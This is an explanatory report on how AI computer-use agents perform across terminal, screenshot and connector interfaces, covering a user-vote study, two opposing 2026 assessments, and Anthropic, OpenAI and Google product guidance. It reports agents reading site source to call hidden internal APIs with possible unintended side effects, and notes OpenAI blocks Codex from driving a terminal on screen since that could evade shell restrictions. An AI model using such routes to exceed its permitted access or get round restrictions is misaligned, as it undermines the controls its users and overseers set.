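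Wang and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the tasks. The users' requests averaged about 17 words, were often vague, and more often had no single right answer. The agents' ranking also changed when the researchers separated requests that resembled OSWorld's tasks from those that didn't.

Users also judged how an agent worked. Correctness affected their votes most, but they sometimes preferred an agent that failed if it had made sensible partial progress or tried to repair its mistakes. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. OSWorld's verifiers give no credit for partial progress, repair attempts, or questions to the user.

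When both agents were correct, users didn't consistently prefer the one that was faster or took fewer steps. This matters for comparing interfaces because the terminal agent's clearest advantages in controlled studies are speed and lower cost. But these users weren't paying for the tokens, and they may have cared less about delays in a trial than they would at work.

### Did the extra tools make the agent worse?

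Wang and colleagues conclude that adding tools to a screenshot agent can reduce both its accuracy and users' satisfaction. They found CoAct-1 competitive on technical work such as debugging, but on general tasks it often wrote code where clicking would have been simpler. When the code failed, users could not tell from the recording what had gone wrong. CoAct-1's successful runs averaged about three steps, so code was very quick when it suited the task.

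This is a plausible account of CoAct-1 but weak evidence about tools in general, because it rests on 110 votes on one agent. CoAct-1's correctness rate has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so chance could just barely explain even its ten-point deficit against Claude Sonnet 4. The two agents also used different models. Operator, OpenAI's own screenshot agent, is a closer comparison because CoAct-1 used an OpenAI computer-use model for its clicking. Users marked CoAct-1 correct slightly more often than Operator but rated it slightly lower, and both differences could be due to chance.

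The study's design probably also favoured agents that worked visibly. Users judged recordings of the screen, which don't show work done in code. The researchers removed requests that didn't suit a graphical interface and discarded votes on runs that produced only code without interaction. About 45% of the sessions that users set up started in Chrome, compared with 14% in LibreOffice, so the tasks leaned towards the web.

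The study gives good evidence that a lead on OSWorld may not carry over to the tasks users ask for, but much less evidence about whether terminal or screenshot agents serve those users better. The requests may also not be typical of real use, because nearly half of the original votes came from paid participants, who had to think of a task to take part.

### Two judgements from 2026

Furze wrote in *Computer Using AI is Solved* (September 2026) that AI could now, for the most part, use a computer. Furze, an author and consultant on AI in education, had just tried Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. He regularly lets Claude operate his browser to manage parts of his website, update course materials and do business administration. His main assistant, Claude Code, runs on a separate computer that holds all his files, and he controls it mostly from his phone.

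Furze's experience is useful because he gives agents his real work on his own accounts. But he is one experienced user who chooses the jobs himself and already knows what the agents are good at. His experience supports the claim that an assistant with several interfaces can do a lot of office work. However, we can learn little from it about how well a model would do from screenshots alone, because much of his set-up is a terminal agent with direct access to files.

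Two months earlier, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The company pointed to the low success rates on OSWorld 2.0 and to a best result of only 26.2% on *Agents' Last Exam*. It also argued that even the successes often had little to do with using the interface:

- To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found an internal API address and sent the reservation there.
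- To buy a train ticket, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus both sent requests straight to the site's API.
- To combine two images in GIMP, GPT-5.5 wrote a Python script.

Steelman Labs accepts that such shortcuts can look like an advantage, but objects that finding a hidden API takes more work than clicking a button, can have side effects the software's makers didn't plan for, and fails when a job can be done only on the screen. It believes agents take these routes because they can't use interfaces as well as people can. As evidence, it cites WebGames, a set of simple web tasks that need ordinary reaction times and mouse control. People succeed on more than 95% of them, and models do far worse.

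Steelman Labs' examples of agents taking shortcuts are real, but the company overstates how common they are. It claims that agents bypassed most of the tasks, whereas OSWorld 2.0 found such shortcuts in only about a third of the runs it checked. Steelman Labs may have counted more kinds of shortcut.

Poor clicking only partly explains why agents avoid the screen. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Opus 4.7 was fairly reliable at clicking but much worse at dragging. Agents may therefore avoid the screen for some operations because they are bad at them, and for others because sending one request is quicker than filling in a booking form.

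Steelman Labs is developing an alternative in which a fast model handles the mouse and keyboard while a larger one plans, so it has a commercial reason to consider existing agents a dead end. Slow reactions are a real problem for an agent that waits seconds between screenshots, as the moving advertisement in OSWorld 2.0 showed. But code can sometimes solve the problem without a second model, as it did for Simular's agent in Chrome's dinosaur game.

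The two judgements conflict less than their titles suggest. Furze asks whether an assistant can get his work done by any method, while Steelman Labs asks whether it can operate any interface that a person can. An agent could meet Furze's standard and still fail Steelman Labs' test, particularly if it does the work without using the screen. The models also changed between July and September. OpenAI reports a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on *Agents' Last Exam*, more than twice the figure that Steelman Labs cited, though the two scores may not use the same measure.

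### What current products try first

Companies that sell general assistants have had to decide which interface an agent should use when several would work. Anthropic publishes its order for Claude Cowork, its desktop assistant for general work, in Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*:

1. Claude uses a connector, a ready-made link to a service such as Gmail, Google Drive or Slack, if there is one.
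2. Without a connector, it may work in a browser.
3. It clicks and types in desktop applications when it has no more precise tool.

Anthropic calls connectors the fastest and most reliable route. It gives the example of fetching Slack messages, which takes seconds through the connector but much longer on the screen, with more errors. It also warns that complicated tasks on the screen sometimes need a second attempt. Anthropic described the same preference for connectors in March, when it introduced the feature in *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026).

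Screen access is still useful for applications without connectors, such as a company's internal dashboard. One risk is that Claude can read anything visible in the applications it has permission to use. Anthropic advises against using screen access for bank accounts, legal documents or medical information.

OpenAI similarly recommends screen control in its Codex app for tasks that command-line tools and structured integrations can't handle well. If an application has a plugin or an MCP server, the company recommends using that for data and repeated operations, and using the screen for visual inspection. It also prevents Codex from operating a terminal window through the screen, because an agent could use one to get around the restrictions on its shell.

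OpenAI offers the same combination for work other than programming. The examples in OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* include finding over-budget categories in a spreadsheet and starting a playlist in Spotify. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks, can also use local files and desktop applications with the user's permission, according to *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. According to *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use a connected app instead of a browser running on OpenAI's servers when the app can do the job directly. That browser can't sign in to websites or make payments, so it can't complete many personal errands.

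"Screen control" in these products sometimes uses more than screenshots. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, a hands-on review from April 2026, found that Codex reads the accessibility tree of Mac applications. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a newer feature that lets a website offer ChatGPT its own operations, such as updating a shopping cart. These operations work on the user's open page and in their signed-in session, so the user can watch the changes. A site that adopted this feature would give agents an API while keeping its visible interface.

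Google also combines interfaces. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* describes Gemini Agent as working through connected apps such as Google Workspace and through a live web browser, though it is less clear which it tries first. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* reported in June 2026 that the model offers developers screen control alongside code execution, search and calls to predefined functions. Google's first model for screen control, from October 2025, was a separate one that worked best in browsers and wasn't yet ready to control a whole desktop, according to Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*.

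These choices deserve some weight because Anthropic and OpenAI both sell screen control and have reason to promote it, yet both recommend another route when one is available. They can also see how their products perform across many users. But they don't publish success rates for each route, and they have other reasons to prefer connectors, which are cheaper to run and easier to restrict.

The preference is also for text over the screen, not specifically for the terminal. A connector gives the model a fixed list of operations, so the assistant is a tool-use agent for that part of the job. Bechard and colleagues' agents did worst with such lists when the operations were narrow. Connectors may suit these products mainly because people who don't program can approve access to their email more easily than they can judge a shell command.
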